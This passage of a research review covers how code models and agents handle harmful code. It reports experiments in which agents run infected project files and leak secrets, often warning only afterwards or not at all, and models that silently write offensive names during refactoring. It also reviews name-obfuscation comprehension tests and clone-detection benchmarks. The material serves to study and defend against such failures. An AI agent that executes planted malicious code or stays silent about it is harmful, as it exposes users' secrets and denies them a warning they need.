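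A low leak rate does not show that the agent recognized the threat. Agents fixing bugs inspect and edit selected files, so they have fewer chances to run the infected one. Very short, vague requests also reduced leaks, from 24.2% to 19.4%, without making warnings more common. In one pair of runs, the agent made 52 tool calls after a normal request and 37 after a terse one, and the shorter run ended before it reached the infected tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the overall drop could occur because vague requests make agents explore more and find the malicious code, or because agents do less. The second explanation fits the data better, because agents opened the infected file about equally often after both kinds of request.

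The records of which files the agents opened help with another question, which is whether agents fail to warn because they never see the code:

| | Setting up the project | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the infected file | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Agent gave a warning, if it opened the file | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| Secret leaked, if the agent opened the file | 26.4% | 51.3% |

Agents running tests usually opened the file, but in nearly nine out of ten of those runs they gave no warning. Zhu and colleagues think the agent interprets files differently depending on the task, treating configuration files as something to audit during setup and test files as tools to use during a test run. This is plausible, but the malicious code was in a configuration file for the setup task and in a test file for the test run. Code that contacts an outside server may look stranger in a configuration file.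 Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment with the same infected file in both tasks.

### Offensive names in harmless programs

Tan and colleagues and *Think Before You Code* study names that can upset a reader but have no effect on what the code does. An example of such a name is d_genocide(), a Linux kernel function that developers renamed in version 6.19 because of guidelines on inclusive language. Their tests differ from the infected projects because the harmful part is an offensive word in the request, which a model can detect without understanding any code.

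Tan and colleagues found that 32 of the 66 refactoring types in a standard catalog could introduce offensive text, usually through a new name. They combined these with harmless Java programs and 100 offensive words and phrases from 13 categories. The five models they tested gave a warning in only about 8% of replies. CodeLlama had the lowest rate of silently producing the offensive name, 38.13%, but another 48.50% of its replies contained neither the name nor a warning. In such replies, the researchers found, it tended to explain the code instead of carrying out a difficult refactoring, so its low rate does not show good judgment. GPT-4o-mini rarely failed at the task and silently produced the name 85.66% of the time.

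When asked to put the same words into a comment, the models declined with a warning in 20.46% of replies, compared with 7.49% for refactoring. Inserting a comment is easier, so fewer replies were plain failures, but that does not explain the whole difference. Among replies that contained either offensive text or a warning, the models still warned in about 25% of the comment replies and 11% of the refactoring replies. A word in a comment looks like ordinary prose, which may be closer to the examples used in safety training.

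*Think Before You Code* added a renaming instruction to 591 short programming tasks from two standard benchmarks. It used five offensive words per task, one in each prompt, for a total of 2,955 prompts. It gave each of the four outcomes introduced earlier a damage score: 2 for the offensive word without a warning, 1 for the word with a warning, 0 for a warning alone and −1 for neither.

The average damage score excludes replies with neither. GPT-5.4-mini, which reasons before it answers, averaged 1.62 on both benchmarks, almost the same as the older GPT-4o-mini. If every scored reply had received either 2 or 0, an average of 1.62 would mean silent compliance 81% of the time. For these two models, it made little difference whether the word was meant for a parameter, a comment, a piece of text or a local variable.

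The proposed remedy, dual reasoning, is a longer prompt and needs no retraining. The model first writes a short check of the language in the instruction and says how it will neutralize anything harmful. It then reviews what the function must do, and only after that writes the code. The prompt includes a worked example. These are the results on HumanEval, the smaller of the two benchmarks, where "working code" is the share of replies that passed the benchmark's tests:

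| Model | Damage, ordinary prompt | Damage, dual reasoning | Working code, ordinary prompt | Working code, dual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.62 | 0.12 | 94.63% | 95.98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.61 | 0.53 | 71.83% | 87.07% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.89 | 1.51 | 71.71% | 85.98% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2.00 | 0.22 | 30.61% | 60.98% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1.58 | 0.21 | 23.17% | 32.07% |
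| CodeGemma-7B | 1.24 | 0.03 | 28.05% | 4.27% |

With dual reasoning, the share of working code rose in ten of twelve comparisons across both benchmarks, perhaps because the second step makes the model review the requirements. The share fell by less than one percentage point for GPT-5.4-mini on the larger benchmark. The drop was serious only for CodeGemma on HumanEval, where most replies were prose with no usable code. CodeGemma's damage score of 0.03 looks excellent only because the score does not measure whether the user got a program. Dual reasoning also made the input 4.4 times as long on HumanEval.

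To take usefulness into account, *Think Before You Code* combines both aims in a score from 0 to 4:

*score = U × (2.5 × S + 1.5 × W)*

*U* is 1 for code that passes the tests and 0.5 for code that fails them. *S* is 1 if the offensive word is absent, and *W* is 1 if the model gives a warning. If *S* and *W* are both 0, the score is just *U*, and if there is no code, the score is a quarter of the expression in brackets. A refusal with a warning and silent compliance with working code therefore both score 1, although the damage score ranks the first as best and the second as worst. The researchers chose the weights to produce a ranking they considered reasonable and did not derive them from user preferences.

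The worked example in the prompt shows a model spotting and neutralizing an offensive renaming instruction, which is what the benchmark tests. Removing the example raised GPT-5.4-mini's damage score on HumanEval from 0.12 to 0.53 and Qwen2.5-Coder's score on the larger benchmark from 0.36 to 1.47. The prompt's rules also mention malicious logic, but the experiments measured only offensive words, so they provide no evidence that dual reasoning would detect data theft in an infected project.

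### Failure to recognize or failure to report

Silence is ambiguous in both kinds of experiment, but more so when a model repackages an infected project. A model that renames a variable to a slur has to process the slur and write it out, so it can hardly have overlooked the word, though it may not have judged it offensive. A model can repackage a project without working out what a few planted lines do, so its silence is much weaker evidence that it recognized something and kept quiet.

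Tan and colleagues' remedy let Qwen2.5-Coder call a tool to check a suspicious word. The tool sent the word back to Qwen2.5-Coder and asked whether it was harmful. With this tool, refusals with a warning rose from 5.91% to 34.50% for refactoring requests. The model could evidently identify many of the words it had previously written without comment, so ignorance of their meaning does not explain why it failed to flag them before.

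Sajadi and colleagues provide similar evidence about what code does, although for vulnerable rather than malicious code. They selected 50 Stack Overflow questions on which none of their three models had warned about the flaw. When they added a short instruction to address vulnerabilities, GPT-4 warned about 25. When they instead added a description of the flaw from CodeQL, a program that searches code for known security problems, GPT-4 addressed 44. This suggests that GPT-4 could find about half of the flaws when told to look for vulnerabilities, but needed a description of the flaw for most of the rest.

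Some of this success may come from memory. For half of the 50 questions, Stack Overflow users had already pointed out the flaw, and the models may have seen those discussions in training. GPT-4 warned about 19 of these 25 after the short instruction. It warned about only 6 of the other 25, where no one had mentioned security and the researchers had altered the code to make it less familiar.

Models sometimes mention security without being asked. Sajadi and colleagues searched 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that developers shared publicly and found 102 technical ones that mentioned security. ChatGPT brought it up first in 69 of them. Most of these remarks were general advice, such as a reminder to keep users' data safe. A model can give such advice without noticing anything wrong in the code, so not every mention of security should count as recognition.

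An agent's transcript can occasionally show what went wrong. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Codex read the same infected build file in two runs. In the first, it identified the block that sent data out and removed it. In the second, where the request contained typing errors, it concluded that the problem was that Java was missing, installed it and continued the build. It seems to have misunderstood the code in the second run, although it could recognize the threat. Typing errors had no statistically clear effect overall, so the example does not show that they caused the mistake.

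None of these experiments can fully distinguish a model that noticed a problem but did not mention it from one that never checked. Telling a model to look for problems changes the task, so a model that then finds one may be doing an analysis it skipped the first time. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure the model's internal activations during the original request, before anyone mentions security. Even when models report a problem, they can do so too late. Zhu and colleagues found that agents often gave a warning only after the malicious code had run.

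## Comprehension tests that change names and keep behavior

An agent that repackages an infected project without a warning may not have understood what the planted lines do. Asking it to describe the code is a weak check, because anyone can correctly describe a function called sort_numbers after reading only its name. Researchers therefore change the names, keep the operations the same and see whether the model's description changes. The experiments use harmless code and address the first of the four questions, whether a model represents what code does.

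### A sorting function with an averaging function's names

This Python function sorts a list by inserting each number in its proper place:

```python
def sort_numbers(values):
    result = []
    for v in values:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < v:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, v)
    return result
```

Given 3, 1 and 2, it returns 1, 2 and 3. Here is the same function with names that suggest an average:

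```python
def compute_average(scores):
    total = []
    for s in scores:
        count = 0
        while count < len(total) and total[count] < s:
            count += 1
        total.insert(count, s)
    return total
```

The second version still returns 1, 2 and 3, but a reader who trusted the names would expect 2, the average. A third version could use neutral names such as func0 and var0, which give no hint of what the code does. If a model does worse with neutral names than with the original ones, it was using the original names as clues. If it does worse still with the misleading names, and answers 2, it has relied on the names even though the code contradicts them.

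### Face/Off

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind and called it Face/Off. It shows models the same code with its original names, with similar names, with anonymous placeholders, and with confusing names taken from an unrelated "donor" program. Only names defined inside the code change, and an automatic check confirms that everything else is identical. There are four tasks:

- Matching: the model decides whether a short description fits a function. The test uses 600 functions, each with its own description and a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.
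- Search: the model ranks functions against a description. The score averages 1 divided by the position of the right function, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. The table below multiplies this by 100.
- Summarization: the model writes one sentence about the function. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how far its wording overlaps with a reference description.
- Completion: the model sees the first lines of a function, without any description of the problem, and writes the rest. The score is the share of functions that pass the benchmark's tests.

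| Task and model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Search, CodeBERT | 93.05 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| Search, Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| Summarization, GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini | 88.19 | 83.85 | 73.22 |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 89.37 | 57.48 |

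Every model scored lowest with confusing names in every task. Anonymous names usually lowered scores too, although DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed slightly more functions with them. In the matching task, most of the extra errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names and 39.18% when the names were confusing.

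The summarization scores are hard to interpret because ROUGE-L rewards shared words. In a side experiment, Shen and colleagues destroyed the program by putting all the code's words and symbols in random order, and GPT-3.5 scored 15.04. It scored 14.97 on intact code with anonymous names. ROUGE-L therefore gives little evidence of whether a model followed the code's operations. Matching and completion are better evidence, though Shen and colleagues report two different figures for GPT-3.5's matching accuracy with anonymous names, 67.61% and 71.46%. Both lie between its results for original and confusing names, so the ordering is the same with either figure.

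The models are old, with none released after 2024 and CodeBERT dating from 2020. None of them is a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering.

### Whether answers follow the misleading names

Lower scores could simply mean that odd names disturb a model. To test whether names steer the answer, Shen and colleagues showed models a function with two descriptions, its own and the donor's, and asked which one fitted. These are the shares of correct choices:

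| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

In Face/Off, three of the models almost always chose correctly when the names were anonymous, so they did not need descriptive names for this task. When the code used the donor's names, the same three chose the donor's description between 21% and 27% of the time. The names therefore sometimes outweighed sufficient evidence in the code, though the models were still right in about three quarters of cases.

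In one example, Shen and colleagues took a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers in a list from their mean, and gave it names from a function that counts even and odd numbers. The first line still divided the sum of the list by its length, but GPT-3.5 went on to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference.

Even in the anonymous versions, Face/Off keeps the names of outside functions because the code shown does not define them, and these names can reveal a lot about what a program does. In another test, Shen and colleagues moved these names away from the lines that use them. Matching accuracy fell another 2.3 to 3.8 points compared with anonymous code that had a similar amount of inactive code added. The three-way comparison above therefore does not show that models could identify the functions from operations alone.

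### Attempted remedies

Shen and colleagues tried two prompts to warn the models. In one, they included examples of renamed code with correct answers. In the other, they warned that the names might have changed and instructed the model to replace them with neutral placeholders before summarizing the code. Both prompts helped with confusing names, but neither closed the gap. A model that followed the placeholder instruction perfectly would do as well on code with confusing names as on anonymous code, and GPT-3.5's best result stayed below that level.

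Retraining CodeT5, a small open model, on anonymous code raised its score on summaries of code with confusing names from 11.69 to 14.95, but lowered its score on code with original names from 22.64 to 20.85. Training on an equal mix of original and anonymous code preserved the score on original names but raised the score on confusing names only to 12.34. The effects of all the remedies were measured in ROUGE-L, which has the weakness described above.

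*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) adjusts a model's attention, which controls how much weight it gives to different parts of its input. On code deliberately made hard to read, the share of explanations that traced the program step by step rose from 71.3% to 87.3% with the adjustment. The comparison included only programs that the model answered correctly both with and without the adjustment, so it doesn't measure any change in accuracy.

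### When nearby code settles the answer

Names provide useful information in many of these tasks, so a drop in performance does not always indicate a fault. Shen and colleagues therefore added a control in which the name is unnecessary. They selected 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, can be determined from the surrounding lines, and asked three models to identify it.

Changing the variable's name had little effect. Accuracy differed from the original-name result by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did better with a misleading name (84.9%) than with an anonymous one (79.5%).

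The control suggests that models rely less on names when a few nearby lines are enough to determine the answer. However, it changed only one name at a time, while the main tests changed every eligible name in the function. Some of the difference may arise because fewer names changed, or because identifying a type is easier than describing a whole function.

### What a program does and what it is for

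Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models and separated two kinds of code. The first consisted of classes (bundles of data and functions) that resemble ordinary software and have descriptive names. The second consisted of solutions to programming contests, where variables often have one-letter names anyway. GPT-4o scored the summaries for how well they captured the code's purpose and behavior, among other qualities:

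| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The average loss was 18.6 points for classes and 3.4 points for contest code. One class implements Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins, but without them it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game.

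The second summary describes the operations correctly but leaves out the code's overall purpose. Part of this loss may be unavoidable. A careful reader could recognize Minesweeper from its rules, but a class that stores student records may be identical, apart from its names, to one that stores employee records. In that case, nobody could recover the purpose from behavior alone.

An earlier case study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023), reported that ChatGPT could explain contest solutions but could not usefully review versions with new names. Those versions also contained dummy code, so the names may not have been the only cause.

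### Changing what the symbols mean

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, reversed the design by keeping the text of a program and changing the rules of the language. They gave eleven models a program in a small language based on C, along with formal rules defining every operation, and asked them to predict the final values of its variables. In the "swapped" version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so a plus sign meant subtraction. Another version replaced the familiar symbols with ones from a rare ancient script, which only the rules explained.

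These are results for 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules in one of the two notations that Thimmaiah and colleagues used:

| Model | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
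| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Most models had little trouble matching individual rules to plain-English descriptions, so they could read the notation. Nearly all of them found familiar symbols with new meanings harder than symbols with no familiar meaning. In Face/Off, misleading names likewise hurt performance more than uninformative ones did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on short programs, but its advantage shrank on long ones. On 165 machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with standard rules, 26% with swapped meanings and 49% with unfamiliar symbols. Only four models managed to write out every step of execution for any of the short programs, and the best result was 35%.

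This is less direct evidence than Face/Off about how models read ordinary code. A plus sign nearly always means addition, so a model that treats it that way will usually be right. Thimmaiah and colleagues show that models struggle to set aside a strong habit even when given the correct rules, but not that models misread programs whose symbols have their usual meanings.

### Predicting output with newer models

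A stricter test gives the model a program and an input and asks for the exact output, so an answer gets no credit for merely sharing words with the correct one. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) used this test on nine models, later including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It made five kinds of changes that preserve a program's behavior: renaming variables, reversing comparisons, swapping the two branches of a condition, rewriting one kind of loop as another, and "unrolling" a loop by writing out its last rounds separately.

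Replacing names with random ones was associated with higher accuracy for eight of the nine models. On 479 contest programs, Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 62.6% to 76.6% and GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 98.5%, while Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%. Unrolling loops appeared far more damaging, with GPT-5.2 at 29.0% and Gemini 3 at 29.6%.

How the programs were counted may explain some of these results. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two altered versions of each program and report the share of distinct programs that a model got right after each change. A second version may have given models a second chance, which would make renaming look helpful. Unrolling applies only to programs with suitable loops, and the paper does not give how many programs each change affected. If the percentages are shares of all 479 programs and about 30% of those had such a loop, a model could get every unrolled program right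 and still score about 30%. This would fit the nearly identical scores of the two strongest models. The large drops are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to understand the altered loops.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the explanations models gave for their correct answers on the original contest programs. The experts judged the reasoning flawed in 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, 10.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's and 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A correct output from a weak model may therefore be little evidence that it understood the program. The two newest models' explanations nearly always matched the code, though these models may have seen the programs in training.

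Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also used. They replaced names with common ones from real projects that were unlikely to suit the function. The eleven open models lost between 1.1 and 6.5 points. The results for the two strongest models contradict those of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska:

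| Model | Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, original | Renamed | Spiess and colleagues, original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 99.24% | 75.75% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.8% | 66.2% | 99.24% | 98.37% |

In one experiment renaming hurts only Gemini 3, and in the other it hurts mainly GPT-5.2. Even on unchanged code, the two experiments' results differ by 13 and 22 points. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked for an explanation and let these models try again after a wrong answer. Spiess and colleagues used default settings and told models to give only the answer. Neither table shows how much either model depends on names in general.

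GPT-5.2's drop in the second experiment may have little to do with names. With the original names but new inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.12% to 79.61%. With the original programs and inputs but a prompt that also mentioned types and errors, it fell to 76.17%. Renaming and these two changes each brought accuracy to between 75% and 80%. Spiess and colleagues leave much of this unexplained. GPT-5.2 may have memorized the published benchmark in its usual form, and its real accuracy without written reasoning may have been nearer 76%. Any change to the familiar question would then lower its score.

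The weakness seems smaller in some newer models. In Spiess and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point from renaming, and GPT-5 Nano lost about three. *Capture the Flags* (2026) also found that renaming had little effect on agents that could use tools to solve security puzzles. But *When Names Disappear* found that scores for predicting the output of contest code fell from 85.4% to 71.2% after renaming, and Gemini 3's results depend heavily on the set-up. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), which covered 400 cases, still found gaps in models' ability to predict what programs do when they worked without tools.

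### Human readers use names too

Relying on names is often sensible, because programmers choose them to tell other people what code does. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021), meaningful names for intermediate results helped human readers in five of six cases. Misleading names also make code harder for people to understand. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed developers real functions as written or with variables renamed a, b, c and so on. Some of the real names were worse than the letters, although the original programmers presumably did not mean to mislead anyone. A model that relies on names being accurate therefore has much in common with a human reader.

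Two related studies allow a rough comparison. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short functions. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small models. The two models that did best on the original code were both reasoning models:

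| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.46% | 38.68% | 38.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names lowered these two models' scores by 11 to 12 points and the students' by about 2. The students may have compensated by working more slowly, since their average time rose from 140 seconds to about 200 once the code had changed. Their small loss is also uncertain, because the 600 answers were spread across five versions of the code, an average of 120 each, so a drop of 2.44 points is about three answers. The "original" functions already had neutral function names, which removed a major clue before the comparison began.

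The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names, rising from 40.48% to 55.56%, and no model did. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts depend less on names and more on structure. They may be right, but these experts were still undergraduates, and the group was so small that the rise could be chance. The comparison supports the claim that some small reasoning models are easier to mislead than students who take their time, but it cannot establish how current models compare with professional programmers.

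### What this means for harmful code

None of these experiments included harmful code or asked a model to judge whether code was safe. If the results carry over to safety judgments, a model that infers what code does from its names could miss harmful behavior when the names reveal little, or refuse a harmless program because its names sound alarming.

The size of either problem would probably depend on where the evidence of harm appears. A single operation can show that a program deletes a system file, much as a nearby line can show a variable's type. Ransomware is closer to the Minesweeper example, since a model could describe every step correctly and still miss the program's purpose.

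However, models' dependence on names cannot easily explain their low refusal rates for translation in RMCBench, because the malicious code there presumably kept its original names and comments.

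## Clone detection as a test of recognizing the same function

Two pieces of code are clones if they are copies of each other or do the same thing. Developers look for clones because a bug in one usually has to be fixed in the others. Clone detection is relevant to this report because it tests whether a model can tell that two programs behave alike when they look different, without requiring the model to describe either one.

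### Four types of clone

Researchers sort clones by how much the two pieces of code differ:

- Type 1: only comments and layout differ.
- Type 2: names and fixed values, such as numbers, differ too.
- Type 3: some statements also differ, but the code is still similar in form.
- Type 4: the two pieces do the same thing in different ways.

These two Python functions add up the numbers from 1 to n and are Type 4 clones:

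```python
def total_loop(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total

def total_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

The loop and the formula both return 15 when n is 5. They have almost no operations in common, so a detector has to work out what each one computes. They also don't agree on every input. When n is −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. Java's standard integers stop at 2,147,483,647, so the formula's multiplication overflows once n reaches 46,341, while the loop remains correct up to 65,535. A line-by-line translation of the formula from Python to Java could therefore change its behavior.

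The transformation tasks in this report produce clones. Renaming variables, as in Face/Off, gives a Type 2 clone. Refactoring often gives a Type 3 clone, and a faithful translation is a clone in another language. If a model judges safety by behavior, it should reach the same verdict on a program and on its faithful translation. If the verdicts differ, something other than behavior affected at least one of them. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence that the model judges by behavior, since a model that called every program safe would also produce them.

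### Five models and two kinds of code

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with four prompts, using seven datasets built from two collections. CodeNet contains solutions to programming contest problems, and two correct solutions to the same problem count as clones. BigCloneBench, the standard dataset in the field, contains Java code from open-source projects. The main dataset from each collection had 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs, with the same spread of surface similarity.

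The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

On a balanced dataset, a detector that answers "clone" every time has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The table shows each model's best result on the main CodeNet dataset and the result of the same prompt on BigCloneBench, calculated from the published difference:

| Model | CodeNet | BigCloneBench |
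|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.943 | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.934 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.899 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.832 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.758 | 0.75 |

Scores were similar for contest code in Java, C, C++ and Python, so the programming language mattered much less than the collection the code came from. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score on the main CodeNet dataset ranged from 0.345 to 0.832 across prompts.

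The drop on BigCloneBench was largest for clones that looked least alike. With its best prompt, o3-mini recognized 126 of 140 such pairs from CodeNet but only 1 of 140 from BigCloneBench. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on contest code does not carry over to open-source software. That may be true, but the two collections also define clones differently. Scores fell by an average of 0.44 with the prompt that asked whether two programs solve the same problem with the same inputs and outputs, and by 0.17 to 0.26 with the other three prompts. A model that follows this strict definition will reject many pairs that BigCloneBench labels as clones.

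### What BigCloneBench counts as a clone

BigCloneBench collects code that performs common tasks, such as copying a file. The candidates came from a search of 25,000 Java projects, and people then checked them. Two snippets count as clones if both perform the chosen task, even if one of them also does something else. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one snippet that copies a file to a local folder and another that uploads a file to a remote server. BigCloneBench would treat them as clones, although the difference could matter a lot to someone worried about data theft. In an earlier manual check cited in the paper, 86 of 100 file-copying pairs did not count as clones when the shared task had to be each snippet's main or only purpose.

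BigCloneBench also assigns each snippet only one of the chosen tasks, even if the snippet performs several, as Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*. Some real clones therefore have no label, and a detector that finds one may be marked wrong. About 97% of the labeled pairs in the full dataset are clones, and more than half of those clones concern copying files.

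The most serious problem for testing comprehension is that clones in BigCloneBench tend to share names. Its creators found candidates partly by searching for keywords, so they were more likely to find code with similar names. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, listed the 20 most frequent names for each of ten tasks and measured how far the lists overlapped:

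*overlap = names in both lists ÷ names in either list*

In BigCloneBench, the average overlap in names between tasks was 0.038, or one or two shared names out of 20. In OJClone, a collection of student programs, it was 0.469, or about 13 shared names. A detector could thus do well on BigCloneBench by learning which names belong to which task.

To test this, Yu and colleagues built a deliberately crude detector that relied mainly on which names appeared in the code. It also used which kinds of statement appeared, but not their order or how they fitted together. On BigCloneBench, its F1 was 0.93, the same as ASTNN, a far more elaborate detector that analyzes code structure. On OJClone, the crude detector scored 0.70 and ASTNN scored 0.98.

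### Removing the names

Yu and colleagues then replaced the names of types, variables and methods in BigCloneBench with neutral ones. They kept calls to outside functions because these are essential to what the code does. They trained and tested the crude detector and three advanced ones on both versions:

| Detector | Original names throughout | Trained on original, tested on neutral | Neutral names throughout | Trained on neutral, tested on original |
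|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| FA | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Crude detector | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The advanced detectors could still detect clones without the original names if they had been trained without them. Detectors trained with the names came to depend on them, and their scores fell sharply when the names changed. A high score on the original dataset therefore does not show whether a detector relies on names or on other evidence.

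However, training on neutral names did not make the detectors judge code by what it does. The crude detector still scored 0.83, probably because the remaining function calls reveal a lot about the task. When Yu and colleagues removed all the words from the code and left only its grammatical structure, the advanced detectors scored between 0.66 and 0.77. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the structure alone lacks some of the information needed to tell what the code does.

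These are small, specialized detectors, and the result may not apply to large language models. But the experiment shows how training can teach a system to use names even when it could use other evidence. Safety training could have a similar effect if alarming words usually accompany the harmful examples.

### Functions absent from training

A detector may also learn to recognize particular tasks without learning to compare programs. Sonnekalb and colleagues trained CodeBERT on part of BigCloneBench and tested it on the rest. Its F1 was 94.4% on the usual test, 68.3% on new snippets and 49.0% on new tasks. Precision stayed near 98%, but if about 97% of the test pairs are clones, as in the full dataset, labeling every pair a clone would give about 97% precision. On new tasks, recall fell to 32.7%, so CodeBERT missed about two thirds of the clones.

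Kitsios and colleagues ran a broader test with three specialized detectors. They first trained each one on 22 tasks from BigCloneBench and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 23. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, a set of answers from Stack Overflow, and then did the reverse. Average F1 fell by 31 points. The table shows the scores before and after a remedy, described below:

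| Detector | Tasks seen in training | One task left out | Trained on BigCloneBench, tested on Stack Overflow code | Trained on Stack Overflow code, tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 → 85.7 | 65.7 → 84.1 | 63.2 → 67.6 |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 → 73.6 | 65.2 → 70.7 | 42.7 → 68.3 |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 → 75.6 | 63.8 → 64.4 | 49.8 → 67.2 |

The remedy was contrastive learning, which changes what the detector optimizes. The detector turns each snippet into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Training pulls clones together and pushes other pairs apart until they are at least a chosen margin, *m*, from each other. If *d* is the distance between two snippets, the penalty, apart from a constant factor, is:

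*d² for a clone pair; max(0, m − d)² for any other pair*

With a margin of 0.5, a clone pair at a distance of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.09. A non-clone pair receives a penalty of 0.04 at the same distance and none at a distance of 0.6. These penalties are meant to train the detector to learn a general measure of similarity that also works for new tasks.

The remedy recovered about 9 points on average, a little over a quarter of the loss. The best result was CodeBERT's on Stack Overflow code, where accuracy rose from 49.8%, no better than guessing, to 84.8%. Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. ASTNN had the largest F1 gain in the study, 26 points in the last column, but its accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 58.2%. A detector that called every pair a clone would get an F1 of about 67.

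Kitsios and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt included one pair of clones and one pair of non-clones as examples. When the examples came from a different task, F1 fell by only 3 points on average, to between 59% and 68%. The models' training data probably included similar code, so the small drop does not show that they can handle entirely new functions. To improve these models' results, the researchers had the two examples share a snippet, which highlighted the difference between clones and non-clones. F1 rose by 5 points for Llama and 3 for GPT-4o, with no significant change for the third model.

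On OJ, the collection of student programs from which OJClone comes, the same three models scored between 95% and 99%. Clones in OJ have the same main purpose, so these scores suggest that much of the difficulty with BigCloneBench comes from its loose definition of a clone. OJ is also easier because its non-clone pairs solve different problems, so a model can reject them by recognizing what each program is about, without checking exactly what it does.

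### Clones across languages

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, made the comparison much harder. They took contest solutions in C++, Java and Python and paired correct ones with each other or with failed attempts at the same problem. A failed attempt usually has the same purpose as a correct solution and may differ in only one important detail. These are the shares of correct answers for four of the nine models, averaged over the languages:

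| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, not equivalent | Different languages, equivalent | Different languages, not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 88.3% | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 92.7% | 63.0% | 89.8% |
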